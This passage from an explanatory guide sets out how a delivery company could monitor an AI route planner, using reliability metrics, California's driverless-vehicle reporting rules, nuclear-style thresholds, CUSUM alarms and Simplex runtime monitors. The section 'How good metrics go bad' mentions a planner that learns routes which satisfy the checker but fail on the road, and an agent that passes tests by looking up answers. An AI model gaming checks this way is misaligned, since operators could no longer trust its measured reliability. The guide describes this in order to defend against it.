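The tests used 165 general tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors. Including the faulty tasks made agents look more overconfident than they were, because the answer key sometimes marked correct solutions wrong. An operator should check its own test answers before attributing poor results to the planner.

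To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so the score means little without accuracy. Consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

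Robustness is accuracy under some disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, changed the names and formats of data, and reworded each instruction five ways. Most models coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but many did worse when instructions were reworded.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after it finished a task how confident it was that it had succeeded. *Calibration* is good if, for example, tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is the chance that a successful task received higher confidence than a failed one. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has tended to improve on the airline tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

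The difference matters to a company that wants to send doubtful plans to a dispatcher. A planner that reports 90% confidence in every plan and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the company choose which plans to check.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs. They counted broken rules and graded their severity separately. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare.

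These results come from two sets of tasks, with one supporting program for each, and a language model judged the violations. Developers have since replaced the newest models in the study. The methods will probably stay useful longer than the scores, and the delivery company could apply them by running 100 stored orders through its planner five times each and repeating the test every month. There is less published guidance on changes over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and found 105 mainly about behaviour and only 14 mainly about whether a system stays valid over time.

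### What an average can hide

Suppose one of the delivery company's twelve districts accounts for 500 of the 10,000 daily plans and 1 of the 20 daily rejections. If rejections there rise to 6 a day, the company's total rises only to 25, which looks like an ordinary day even though the district's rejection rate is six times what it was.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* that averages mislead in this way whenever an agent's tasks vary in difficulty. Common, easy tasks dominate the average, while the serious failures occur in rare, hard ones. A system with 87% average accuracy may be dependable on routine work but erratic on the cases that matter most. The scores are also unreliable because graders disagree and many tasks have no single right answer. Boston and colleagues recommend measuring variation as well as the average, and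 sorting findings by severity before anyone reads them.

They tested the approach on an AI system for auditing company accounts. They generated 120 sets of ten accounting documents and ran the system 220 times, with one planted error in each of 100 runs. The system was deliberately immature. It treated every document as an invoice, and the step that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. One monitor produced 10,057 of the 10,453 findings by reporting the effects of the invoice fault about 46 times in every run.

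Boston and colleagues expected variation to separate the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, but the two groups looked the same because the effect of the invoice fault was large enough to hide all others.

Sorting by severity appeared to work better. It sent 243 findings to a person, a 43-fold reduction. However, 220 of them came from a monitor that fired once in every run because the test software had counted hidden Macintosh files as missing documents, which leaves 23 findings. Boston and colleagues had also assigned severities to the monitors in advance, so the experiment shows that their rules sort findings as designed, but not that the 23 were the failures most worth investigating.

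The experiment better supports a narrower point, that an operator should repair a large, constant fault before trusting any finer metric. It hardly tests the claim about averages, because the audit system detected no errors, easy or hard. That claim rests on sound arithmetic, as in the case of the single bad district.

The remedy is to split each metric by district, hour and type of order, and compare each group with the rest. Boston and colleagues judge each run against the average and spread of the other runs, because including an extreme run would widen the spread and make that run look normal. The delivery company can likewise compare each district with the other eleven.

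### How California changed its metrics

For years, California required companies that tested driverless cars to report their *disengagements* annually. The California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required it, for example when a test driver had to take control. The companies questioned the value of the data, but in 2020 it was still the only standardised measure of the technology, according to Claims Journal (2020).

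Outsiders used disengagement figures to judge companies. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, noted that the robotaxi developer Nuro had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, compared with 103 in 210,544 miles the year before. The distance per disengagement had fallen from about 2,040 miles to about 650. Worse software could explain the drop, but so could a move to harder streets or an instruction to drivers to take over sooner.

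The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules accepts the industry's argument that many disengagements are routine or precautionary. The old definition counted only disengagements caused by a failure or needed for safety, but someone had to judge what safety required, so a cautious company could have a worse number than a reckless one. Disengagement reports also covered only vehicles with testing permits, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so a company's cars were no longer included once they moved into commercial service.

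On 28 April 2026 the state abolished the reports and introduced three other measures.

| Metric | What a company must report | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | A vehicle that waits for remote advice and then drives on by itself |
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 m/s, with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Every hard stop on a slower street |
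| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Takeovers that the company attributes to another cause |

Immobilisations are clearly a better metric, because everyone behind a stranded car can see it. According to the Assembly's paper, the department had previously learned of them only from social media and news reports. Companies must now report how many minutes the vehicle stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether other vehicles from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. They must also report immobilisations in commercial service.

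Large gaps remain. SFMTA warned in December 2025 that an operator might not regard a car as unable to continue even after it had waited 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote help. It also objected that companies could decide for themselves whether a lane was "active".

The braking rule covers only faster roads because the department wanted to avoid many reports of harmless braking, and unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision at higher speeds. But San Francisco, where most of California's automated driving has happened, has almost no streets fast enough for the rule to apply. The delivery planner's vehicles use streets with limits up to 50 km/h (31 mph), so under California's rule the company would never have to report a hard stop.

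The California DMV closes one loophole by requiring a company to report every takeover prompted by a system failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. The company must still decide whether a malfunction prompted the driver to act, so reporting still depends partly on its judgement. The reporting duties began only in late August 2026, too recently to show whether the new metrics predict crashes better than disengagements did.

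### How good metrics go bad

When a manager rewards a low number, people and software will find ways to lower it. If engineers train the delivery planner to avoid rejections, it may learn routes that satisfy the checker's rules but leave a vehicle stuck just short of a closed section. The engineers can also reduce rejections just as much overnight by deleting a strict rule. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults will give an operator only a false sense of security.

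An AI agent can also pass a test without doing the job, for example by looking up the answer online. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating new variants of a test, instead of reusing a fixed set, to make such shortcuts harder. The delivery company can vary the addresses in its stored orders for the same reason.

A random audit adds protection for little effort. If someone at the delivery company examines 20 accepted plans a day, or 600 in 30 days, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 1 plan in 200. They must still recognise the fault when they see it. The audit will almost never find the planner's closed-road errors, which affect only 1 plan in 100,000, so it can supplement the outcome count but not replace it.

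Staff who correct the planner's mistakes can also hide them from a metric. A dispatcher who sees a vehicle heading for a barrier will divert it, and the closed-road count will stay at 3 a month even as the planner gets worse. The company should save the planner's original route each time a dispatcher changes one, and count the cases in which that route would have failed. It should never reward dispatchers for a low count, or they will stop recording their corrections. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants became popular despite being imperfectly reliable because people review their work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable without that review.

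Changes in *exposure*, the amount of activity that could lead to a failure, are harder to notice. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* reports that autonomous test mileage in California fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. The likely reason is that Waymo, the largest operator, shifted from testing to commercial service. Companies did not have to report commercial miles to the department, so someone relying on these figures alone could wrongly conclude that driverless car use was falling in the state.

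The new rules also require commercial fleets to report monthly mileage, but not by city. In an earlier letter, SFMTA (2025) asked for separate figures for each county and large city, because a company may have trouble in one county and none in another. A statewide rate can improve simply because a company adds easy miles elsewhere.

For the delivery company, the exposure that matters most is the number of road closures. Suppose the city closes 100 streets one month and 3 vehicles drive into them, and the next month it closes 300 and 6 vehicles do. If the number of plans stays the same, entries into closed streets double per plan but fall from 3 to 2 per 100 closures. The company needs to track both rates, because the planner is handling closures slightly better while road crews face twice as many stray vehicles.

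## Set the operating bands and review thresholds

Once the delivery company has chosen its metrics, it has to decide which values require someone to act, what that person must do and how soon. US nuclear power plants have had rules of this kind in their licences since the late 1960s, and the company can use the same form almost unchanged.

### Limits and deadlines in nuclear plants

Every US power reactor's licence includes *technical specifications*, the limits within which the plant may run. The federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, requires these limits to come from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from a training text by the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so that pressure becomes the limit in the licence.

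A *limiting condition for operation* is the lowest level of equipment performance at which a nuclear plant can run safely. If the plant falls below it, the operator must shut down the reactor or take a remedial action that the specifications allow. A *safety limit* is a more extreme limit that protects the barriers holding in radioactive material. Automatic devices must correct the problem before the plant reaches the safety limit. If the plant exceeds it, the operator must shut down the reactor and may not restart it without the regulator's permission.

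The NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, the model specifications for one family of reactors, gives each limiting condition a required action and a completion time. In one example, a pump fails and the crew has seven days to repair it, starting when a senior licensed operator on the shift decides that the plant no longer meets the condition. If the crew misses that deadline, it must bring the reactor to hot standby within 6 hours of the deadline and to cold shutdown within 36 hours of it.

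The time allowed for a repair depends on how much protection remains. A crew has 72 hours to repair part of the emergency cooling system if the rest can still deliver as much flow as one complete set of equipment. If it can't, they must start shutting down within an hour. They also have one hour to restore a faulty containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in. In a 1980 notice, the NRC explained that safety systems have spare components so that no single failure can disable them, and that a plant may run without a spare only for a limited time. By the same reasoning, the delivery company should allow less time to repair a broken checker than to explain a rise in rejections, because a broken checker leaves the planner's routes untested.

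Under the specifications, if a second pump fails and no rule covers two broken pumps, a default rule requires the crew to reach hot standby within seven hours. The second failure doesn't restart the seven-day clock for the first. The NRC warns that a plant with alternating faults in two systems could run indefinitely without ever having both working at once. The delivery company would have the same problem if its planner left the operating band for three days, returned for one and left again, with a new deadline each time. The company should therefore also count the total days out of band each month.

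A plant also counts as failing the limit if it skips a required test and doesn't make it up within a grace period. The delivery company needs the same rule for missing measurements because a broken log can show zero rejections, which would look like a perfect result.

### Colour-coded indicators

Technical specifications mostly concern equipment. To see how well a plant is run overall, the NRC also uses performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Plants submit the figures every quarter, and NRC inspectors verify them.

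A green indicator means normal performance and brings no extra oversight. White means the plant is outside the normal range but still acceptable, and the regulator may look more closely. Yellow means the safety margin has shrunk significantly, and the regulator takes specific action. Red means an unacceptable loss of margin, although some margin remains before the public faces undue risk.

NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains where the borders come from. For the border between green and white, analysts took the worst value each plant had recorded and chose a round number that about 95% of plants had stayed within. They didn't use the average plus two standard deviations because a few very poor plants would have pushed the limit outwards. The other two borders come from risk estimates, where models allow it. An indicator turns yellow at the value that would add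 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of core damage, and red at the value that would add 1 in 10,000.

The NRC set no yellow or red threshold for some indicators, such as unplanned power changes, because the risk models gave no usable number for them. It also tested the indicators on 17 plants whose performance it had already rated. The indicators separated the best plants from the worst but were less effective with average ones. The NRC expects a few serious events to occur with little or no warning from any indicator.

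The delivery company needs one limit for when the planner stops behaving normally and another for when the risk stops being acceptable. It can work out the first from past records, but the second has to come from the safety case.

### What a threshold must specify

A usable threshold specifies a value, a time window, an action, a deadline and an owner. "Investigate if rejections are high" specifies only an action. A complete version would be "If the checker rejects 34 or more plans between midnight and midnight, the duty engineer sorts them by district and by rule before noon." The window is essential because 34 rejections would be worrying in a day but excellent in a week.

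The owner should be a role staffed at all hours, because the planner runs around the clock. The company also has to state what happens if the owner misses the deadline, as the nuclear rules do. Otherwise, a busy engineer can extend the deadline by not answering.

### A limit for one day

The checker rejects 20 plans a day on average, but the number varies by chance. If rejections are independent and their average rate is constant, the daily count follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. Shewhart's rule of three standard deviations then gives:

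upper limit = 20 + 3√20 = 20 + 13.4 = 33.4

The company therefore sets the alert at 34. A healthy planner will reach that number about once a year.

The lower limit is 20 − 13.4 = 6.6, so a day with six or fewer rejections also calls for a review. Someone may have deleted a rule, or the checker may have stopped working. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a proposed system for supervising AI agents that coordinate hospital care, includes a similar alarm. It goes off if the supervising software approves everything and nobody has recently changed the policies.

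The daily limit works well for large jumps. If the average doubles to 40, the company has an 85% chance of seeing an alert on the first day. If it rises only to 30, the chance is 26% a day, and the alert takes four days on average.

### Adding up small rises

The daily limit ignores everything that happened the day before, so five fairly bad days in a row count for no more than one. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the counts exceed a reference value:

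new sum = old sum + today's count − reference value

If the result is negative, the sum returns to zero, so a good week can't build up credit that hides a later fault. To detect a rise from 20 to 30 a day, the company calculates the reference value like this:

reference value = (30 − 20) / ln(30/20) = 10 / ln 1.5 ≈ 24.7

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A count of 24.7 would be equally likely at either rate, so a higher count is evidence for a rate of 30 and a lower one for 20. The company also picks a limit for the sum, for example 20.

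| Day | Rejections | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0 |
| 2 | 31 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 33 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 29 | 21.3 |

No day reaches 34, but the sum passes 20 on day five.

On average, a CUSUM with this limit takes slightly more than four days to detect a rise to 30, which is no faster than the daily limit. But it raises a false alarm only once in several decades, instead of once a year. If the company would accept one false alarm a year, it could lower the CUSUM's limit to about 11 and detect the rise in under three days. The company should run both checks, because the daily limit is easier to explain and catches a sudden jump just as quickly.

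### Rare events

Claim 5 of the safety case, on closed-road entries, still needs an agreed limit. The company expects 3 entries in 30 days. At such small numbers the Poisson distribution is lopsided, so Shewhart's rule is unreliable, and the company should calculate the probabilities directly. If it expects *m* events, the chance of exactly *x* is:

P(*x*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*x* / *x*!

Here e is about 2.718, and *x*! means *x* × (*x* − 1) × … × 1. The chances for every value at or above a limit add up to how often a planner would reach it, using *m* = 3 for a healthy planner and *m* = 6 for one that is twice as bad.

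| Alert at | False alarms, as a share of 30-day periods | Chance of catching a doubled rate in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 entries | 8.4% | 55% |
| 7 entries | 3.4% | 39% |
| 8 entries | 1.2% | 26% |

A limit of 8 gives one false alarm in about seven years but misses a doubled rate in three out of four 30-day periods. No limit makes both errors rare, because 30 days contain too few events.

A longer window makes a doubled rate easier to detect. Over 90 days, an alert at 17 entries has about the same false-alarm rate and catches a doubled rate 62% of the time. Over 180 days, an alert at 29 catches it 90% of the time. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the British government, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) likewise expect that regulators will need 6 to 12 months of data to judge trends in an automated vehicle's safety. But over 180 days at the doubled rate, about 36 vehicles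 will drive into closed roads, 18 more than normal.

The company can use both windows. With a running count, the 30-day limit would reveal a tenfold rise, to one entry a day, in about a week, while the 180-day limit would reveal smaller changes. However, these false-alarm rates apply to non-overlapping periods. Recalculating the past 30 days every morning creates more opportunities for a count of 8 to occur by chance, so false alarms will be more frequent. The company should also investigate every entry, whatever the count.

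### Error budgets

Engineers who run large online services often start instead from an *error budget*, the amount of failure the service can tolerate in a month. Suppose the delivery company can tolerate rejections of only 0.5% of its plans, because each one delays a delivery. It makes 300,000 plans in 30 days, so its budget is 1,500 rejections, or about 2.1 an hour.

The *burn rate* is the actual rate of rejections divided by the allowed rate. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. The company might want an immediate alert if one hour uses 2% of the budget. There are 720 hours in 30 days, and 2% of 720 is 14.4, so such an hour has a burn rate of 14.4. The planner would have 30 rejections in that hour, when it normally has fewer than one. At that rate the budget would run out in 50 hours.

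A second alert can cover slower faults. At a burn rate of 6 for six hours, the planner uses 5% of the budget, or 75 rejections.

An error budget is based on what the company can tolerate, which may be far from normal. A healthy planner uses only 600 of the 1,500 rejections it allows. When the outdated map raised rejections to 50 a day, the burn rate was exactly 1, so neither of these alerts would have gone off. The daily limit and the CUSUM would both have caught the increase.

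The company's first set of thresholds might look like this. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Value and window | Action | Deadline | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 rejections in an hour | Decide whether the planner may continue | 15 minutes | Shift supervisor |
| 34 or more rejections in a day, or 6 or fewer | Sort the rejections by district and rule, and test the checker | Noon the next day | Duty engineer |
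| CUSUM of daily rejections above 20 | Look for a cause in recent changes to the map, software or orders | Two days | Planner engineer |
| 8 closed-road entries in 30 days | Reassess claim 5 | 24 hours | Safety manager |
| No rejection count for two hours | Restore the count or treat the daily limit as crossed | One hour | Shift supervisor |

### Real counts vary more

The formulas assume independent events and a constant rate, but real operations rarely meet either assumption. One wrong street on the map can cause a dozen rejections in a morning, and Saturday rates differ from Tuesday rates.

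Pan and colleagues measured this extra variation in California's disengagement reports from December 2017 to November 2019. They compared each developer's monthly counts with what a Poisson model predicted from its mileage and a steady trend. A *dispersion* of 1 means that the counts vary as much as the model predicts. Cruise and Zoox were close to 1, at 1.09 and 1.12, but Waymo's dispersion was 2.03 and Pony AI's was 2.99. Under the Poisson model, Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to be falling slightly, but after allowing for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no change.

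If the delivery planner's rejections have a dispersion of 2, their standard deviation is √40, or 6.3, and the daily limit should be 39. With the limit still at 34, a standard model for such counts predicts a false alarm about every five weeks instead of once a year. The company can estimate the dispersion by dividing the variance of its daily counts by their average, using data from a few months when it believes the planner was healthy. It can also do what the NRC did and choose a limit that the records rarely exceed, which requires no formula.

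Splitting a metric by district creates more false alarms. If the 20 daily rejections are spread evenly across the twelve districts, each district averages 1.7, and Shewhart's rule sets the alert at 6. The city as a whole then gets a false alarm about every 12 days. Raising the alert to 8 reduces that to one about every eight months, but a district's problems then have to get much worse before anyone reviews them.

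### What an alert is worth

Suppose a monitor raises an alert on 90% of the days when the planner is faulty and on 2% of the days when it is sound. It is tempting to conclude that an alert is almost certainly right. But the chance that it is right also depends on how common faults were to begin with. If *p* is the chance of a fault before the alert, then *Bayes' rule* gives the chance afterwards:

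chance of a fault = 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

The effect is easier to see in 10,000 days.

| | Fault expected on 5% of days | Fault expected on 0.5% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty days | 500 | 50 |
| Alerts on faulty days | 450 | 45 |
| Alerts on sound days | 190 | 199 |
| Chance that an alert means a fault | 70% | 18% |

The first column might describe the week after a new release, and the second a quiet month with no changes. In the quiet month, about four out of five alerts are false. The chance of a fault after an alert is still 18%, which is 37 times higher than before it. That justifies having an engineer spend a morning investigating, but perhaps not losing 40% of deliveries.

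To make alerts more believable, the company should concentrate on reducing false alarms. Cutting them from 2% of sound days to 0.2% would raise the share of alerts that are correct from 18% to 69%. Detecting every faulty day instead would raise it only to 20%.

These rates are guesses until someone checks past alerts. Perren and colleagues suggest sorting the events that a leading measure flags into actual harm, clear risk and false positives. In their hypothetical example, 10% of the flagged events are collisions, 60% are near-collisions and 30% are false, so the measure finds seven times as many useful events as a count of collisions would. If the other 90% were all false, it would find no more useful events than the count. The delivery company could sort its alerts this way every six months and change or drop any threshold that produces mostly false positives.

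Past alerts don't cover faults that no monitor noticed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Dispatchers at the delivery company should therefore be able to demand a review even if every metric is inside its band. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that more sensitive monitors create more work, because staff must check each alert. An operator that keeps adding thresholds may end up with too few people to check the alerts.

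### When to reset the baseline

All these limits depend on a *baseline*, the normal rate of 20 rejections a day. A new release may legitimately change it. If release 4.3 plans more cautiously and averages 12 rejections, the old limit of 34 is too high, because rejections could double without crossing it.

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed using a CUSUM in their hospital system to detect lasting departures from a baseline. The system first measures this baseline in *shadow mode*, when the AI agent drafts actions but carries none out. Under their proposal, the hospital must measure a new baseline whenever it changes the workflow, the set of policies or the AI model. For the delivery planner, the equivalent changes would be a new release, a new set of checker rules and an extension to new districts.

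A new baseline takes time to measure. At about 20 rejections a day, the average is uncertain by about 3 either way after 7 days and by about 1.6 after 30 days. The company can keep the old limits while it measures the new baseline. It can also run the new release in shadow mode beforehand to get an early estimate.

Resetting the baseline on a fixed schedule is dangerous because it can hide a gradual rise in rejections. Suppose the company sets each month's baseline from the month before, and rejections rise by 5% a month. After a year the planner averages 36 rejections a day, but no month looks much worse than the last. The company should reset the baseline only after a listed change, and compare every new baseline with the original one in the safety case. If release 4.3 averages 30 rejections a day, someone has to explain why before 30 becomes the new baseline.

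### Who may loosen a threshold

Someone has to choose the first values, and Perren and colleagues compare two options for automated vehicles. Manufacturers can fit thresholds closely to their own vehicles and streets, but then nobody can compare companies. A regulator can set common thresholds, but small differences in operating conditions may change the risk considerably. They suggest that manufacturers could set the thresholds at first and the regulator could unify them as data accumulate. In either case, the regulator would need detailed evidence for each value.

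Changing a value later should be harder than applying it. A US nuclear plant needs a licence amendment to change one. The owner of the Turkey Point plant in Florida applied in September 2021 to convert its specifications to the standard form and was still sending the NRC additional material in May 2023. Operators can also seek changes to the rules themselves, and *Proposal to Revise LCO 3.0.3* (Murry, 2020) presents an industry group's case for changing the default shutdown rule. A delivery company can use a faster process but still require a written case for each change, submitted to someone who doesn't run the fleet.

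Wu and colleagues propose a lighter procedure. Each adjustable threshold has a permitted range, and the software rejects any value outside it. A safety and operations board must approve changes within the range. Before a change takes effect, staff rerun stored cases under the new rules. They review every case the system would newly block, and a named person must approve every case it would newly allow. The hospital records the value, the reasons for it, the sample behind it, the approver and the date of the last recalibration. The procedure is still only a design. Wu and colleagues have tested the software on a workstation with stored and synthetic patient records, but no hospital has used it in live care.

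The delivery company can apply the same test to its daily limit. If a manager wants to raise the limit from 34 to 40, an engineer lists every past day with 34 to 39 rejections and what each review found. If one of those reviews found the outdated map, whoever approves the change has to explain why missing it would have been acceptable.

Without such a procedure, thresholds tend to drift outwards. Suppose rejections reach 36 on three days in a busy December. Each review takes half a day and finds nothing, so the manager raises the limit from 34 to 40 until January. Nobody lowers it in January, and by the next busy season 40 seems too strict. The harm is easy to overlook because it consists of alerts that never happen. A daily limit of 34 takes four days on average to detect a rise to 30 rejections a day, but a limit of 40 takes about three weeks.

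Frequent false alarms can be a good reason to loosen a limit. Under Wu and colleagues' procedure, a threshold returns to shadow mode for adjustment if staff override the system's decisions too often. But a high override rate can also mean that staff are too busy to review the decisions properly, so clinicians must judge a sample of cases before the new value takes effect. When a hospital calibrates a threshold, those clinicians cannot be the people who wrote the workflow.

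The delivery company can add its own rules. Anyone on duty may tighten a threshold immediately, but nobody may loosen one while an alert on that metric is open. A temporary change expires on a stated date unless the safety manager renews it. The chart of daily rejections shows the original limit beside the current one, so a new engineer can see how far the limit has moved.

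## Build monitors that do not depend on the planner

Every threshold on the delivery company's list depends on an accurate count, and the planner is a poor source for it. If a fault makes the planner lose track of a street closure, its records will show a normal route along an open street. The company therefore needs monitors that stay accurate when the planner is wrong, including a fast one that can stop a single bad plan and a slow one that covers the whole fleet.

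### How a Simplex design works

The usual design for the fast monitor is *Simplex*, a form of *runtime assurance*. Engineers developed it in the 1990s to try out complex new controllers on equipment where a mistake could be dangerous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, although nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A much simpler safe controller may do little more than steady or stop the machine. A safety monitor selects which of the two has control.

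With a planner as the complex part, each step goes as follows:

1. The planner proposes a command.
2. The monitor measures the current state and works out where the command would lead.
3. If the result lies inside a safe region, the command goes through.
4. If it doesn't, a switch disconnects the planner and hands over to the simple controller.
5. The planner regains control once the machine is well inside the region again.

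*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to limit the complex controller's authority to times when the assumptions behind its safety hold. This does not require anyone to prove that the planner is correct.

The safe region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h ten metres from a barrier has hit nothing, but its brakes can no longer save it. The region must contain only states from which the machine can still stay out of trouble. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* gives the formal condition: from every state in the region, at least one available command leads to another state in the region. For a vehicle approaching a barrier, that means:

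d ≥ v² / (2a)

Here d is the distance to the barrier, v is the speed and a is the deceleration under braking. The right-hand side is the braking distance. Each metre of braking reduces both sides by one metre, so a vehicle that starts inside the region stays there.

Few machines have such a simple formula, so the region usually has to be estimated. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that a precise estimate takes computing time that a real-time system may not have, while a rough one has to be cautious, so the monitor takes over earlier than necessary. Nesti and colleagues used a rough estimate for a pendulum that balances upright on a rotating arm. When they varied the numbers in their model by 5%, the safe controller recovered from every state they sampled inside the estimated region, though they note that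 sampling cannot guarantee recovery from every state there.

### How much time the monitor has

The requirement that a monitor act before the safety margin runs out can be written as a condition:

detection time + decision time + action time < time left before the vehicle leaves the safe region

Suppose a delivery vehicle is driving towards the barrier on Mill Street at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when its sensors detect the barrier 60 metres ahead. The vehicle can brake at 4.0 m/s², a figure from *AutoAgent0* (2026), an experiment with a supervisor for driving software.

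braking distance = 13.9² / (2 × 4.0) = 24 m

distance to spare = 60 − 24 = 36 m

time left = 36 / 13.9 = 2.6 seconds

If detection, decision and the brakes' response together take half a second, the vehicle stops 29 metres short of the barrier. If they take three seconds, it hits the barrier at about 25 km/h. On a slippery road where the vehicle can brake only half as hard, the time available for these steps falls from 2.6 seconds to 0.85.

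The planner has an earlier deadline, because a new route only helps if it arrives before the last turning. If a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and that turning is 500 metres ahead when the city publishes the closure, the planner has 36 seconds to send a new route. But claim 2 of the safety case allows a closure notice to take five minutes, in which time the vehicle would cover 4.2 km. Vehicles can therefore miss their turning even when the feed meets its target. The company has to shorten the target or accept that some vehicles will depend on stopping at the barrier.

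The checker can also help vehicles already on the road if it retests all 200 current routes whenever the list of closures changes. In *AutoAgent0*, a rule-based check of one proposed path typically took 12 milliseconds. At that speed, checking 200 routes would take 2.4 seconds.

Sometimes any reaction to a problem would come too late. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts reactive methods, which switch to a fallback after detecting the problem, with proactive ones, which keep a fallback available while the outcome is still uncertain. For example, if a crew has a permit to dig up Mill Street but has not reported starting, the planner could choose a route with a turning just before the site.

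### When the fallback is not enough

Even a timely handover fails if the simple controller cannot handle the situation when it takes over. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, published in June 2026, tested this in a driving simulator. The researchers made a planner skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste its travel budget. They ran each of six set-ups 108 times.

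Without a monitor, the vehicle completed its mission in 44% of runs. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving dangers, such as collisions, detected none of the planning faults, so the success rate stayed at 44%. The delivery company should expect the same result, because a vehicle can drive smoothly and legally down the wrong street. So the driving software's own safety monitor cannot replace the checker.

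A monitor that looked only at the current state of the mission detected faults in 41% of runs, but mostly too late, and success again stayed at 44%. The researchers' own monitor, which predicted several steps ahead, raised success to 73%. When it predicted only one or two steps ahead, success was slightly above half and the fallback took over about 16 times per run. With four steps, success reached 72% and the fallback took over about five times. Longer horizons added almost nothing. The rate of wrongly rejected commands rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, then fell to 2% at eight, which suggests there were too few fault-free runs to measure this rate reliably.

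The fallback had already taken over in all 30 failed runs that the researchers analysed, but its cautious commands were often not enough in dense traffic. Of these runs, 21 took place in dense traffic and 24 involved an ordinary driving-safety failure. The researchers blame weak recovery rather than weak detection. That is mostly fair, but the monitor detected the fault late or not at all in nine of the runs.

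*AutoAgent0*, from October 2026, tests a more capable fallback. A rule-based checker scores each path that the driving software proposes for collision risk, road boundaries, lane keeping and progress. If no path passes, a language model that can interpret camera images picks one of 15 manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Ordinary software turns the choice into exact paths, which the same checker tests. If the checker rejects them all, the model receives the reasons and can try again, up to three calls in total, and the vehicle brakes if no path passes.

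The researchers added these parts one at a time to the driving system SparseDriveV2 and tested it on 200 simulated routes with unusual hazards.

| Set-up | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Checker added; vehicle brakes if no path passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Better detection of objects added | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Recovery manoeuvres added | 83.4% | 0.145 |

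The checker by itself prevented almost four in five collisions, but the vehicle completed slightly fewer routes because it often could not continue after braking. Recovery manoeuvres got it moving again but led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking alone. A path can evidently pass the check and still be unsafe. The checker relies on an estimate of the surroundings, and in this configuration it compared only the end of each path with the map. The final braking doesn't have to pass any check.

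A stricter checker cannot remove this conflict. On a subset of 34 routes, the strictest setting produced no collisions but left the vehicle stalled on 12, while the researchers' preferred setting produced two collisions and two stalls.

The results are also weak evidence of how the language models would perform in real traffic, because the researchers paused the simulator while the models answered. The best-performing models typically took four to five seconds. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 65 metres in 4.7 seconds, so the delivery vehicle would already have driven through the barrier on Mill Street. A real vehicle would have to slow down or stop first and use the model only to find a way out.

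For the delivery company, the most useful idea in *AutoAgent0* is to test the replacement plan as well as the original. If the checker rejects a plan and the company substitutes one of its fixed routes, that route may also run through Mill Street.

### Watch the whole fleet

The slow monitor needs a record of every plan, with the time, the vehicle, the proposed route, the checker's decision and the route the vehicle drove. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* mentions that the robotaxi developer Zoox introduced a "robot monitor" to assess a vehicle's overall health across its hardware and software. The delivery company needs a similar overview of 200 vehicles and the planner that directs them.

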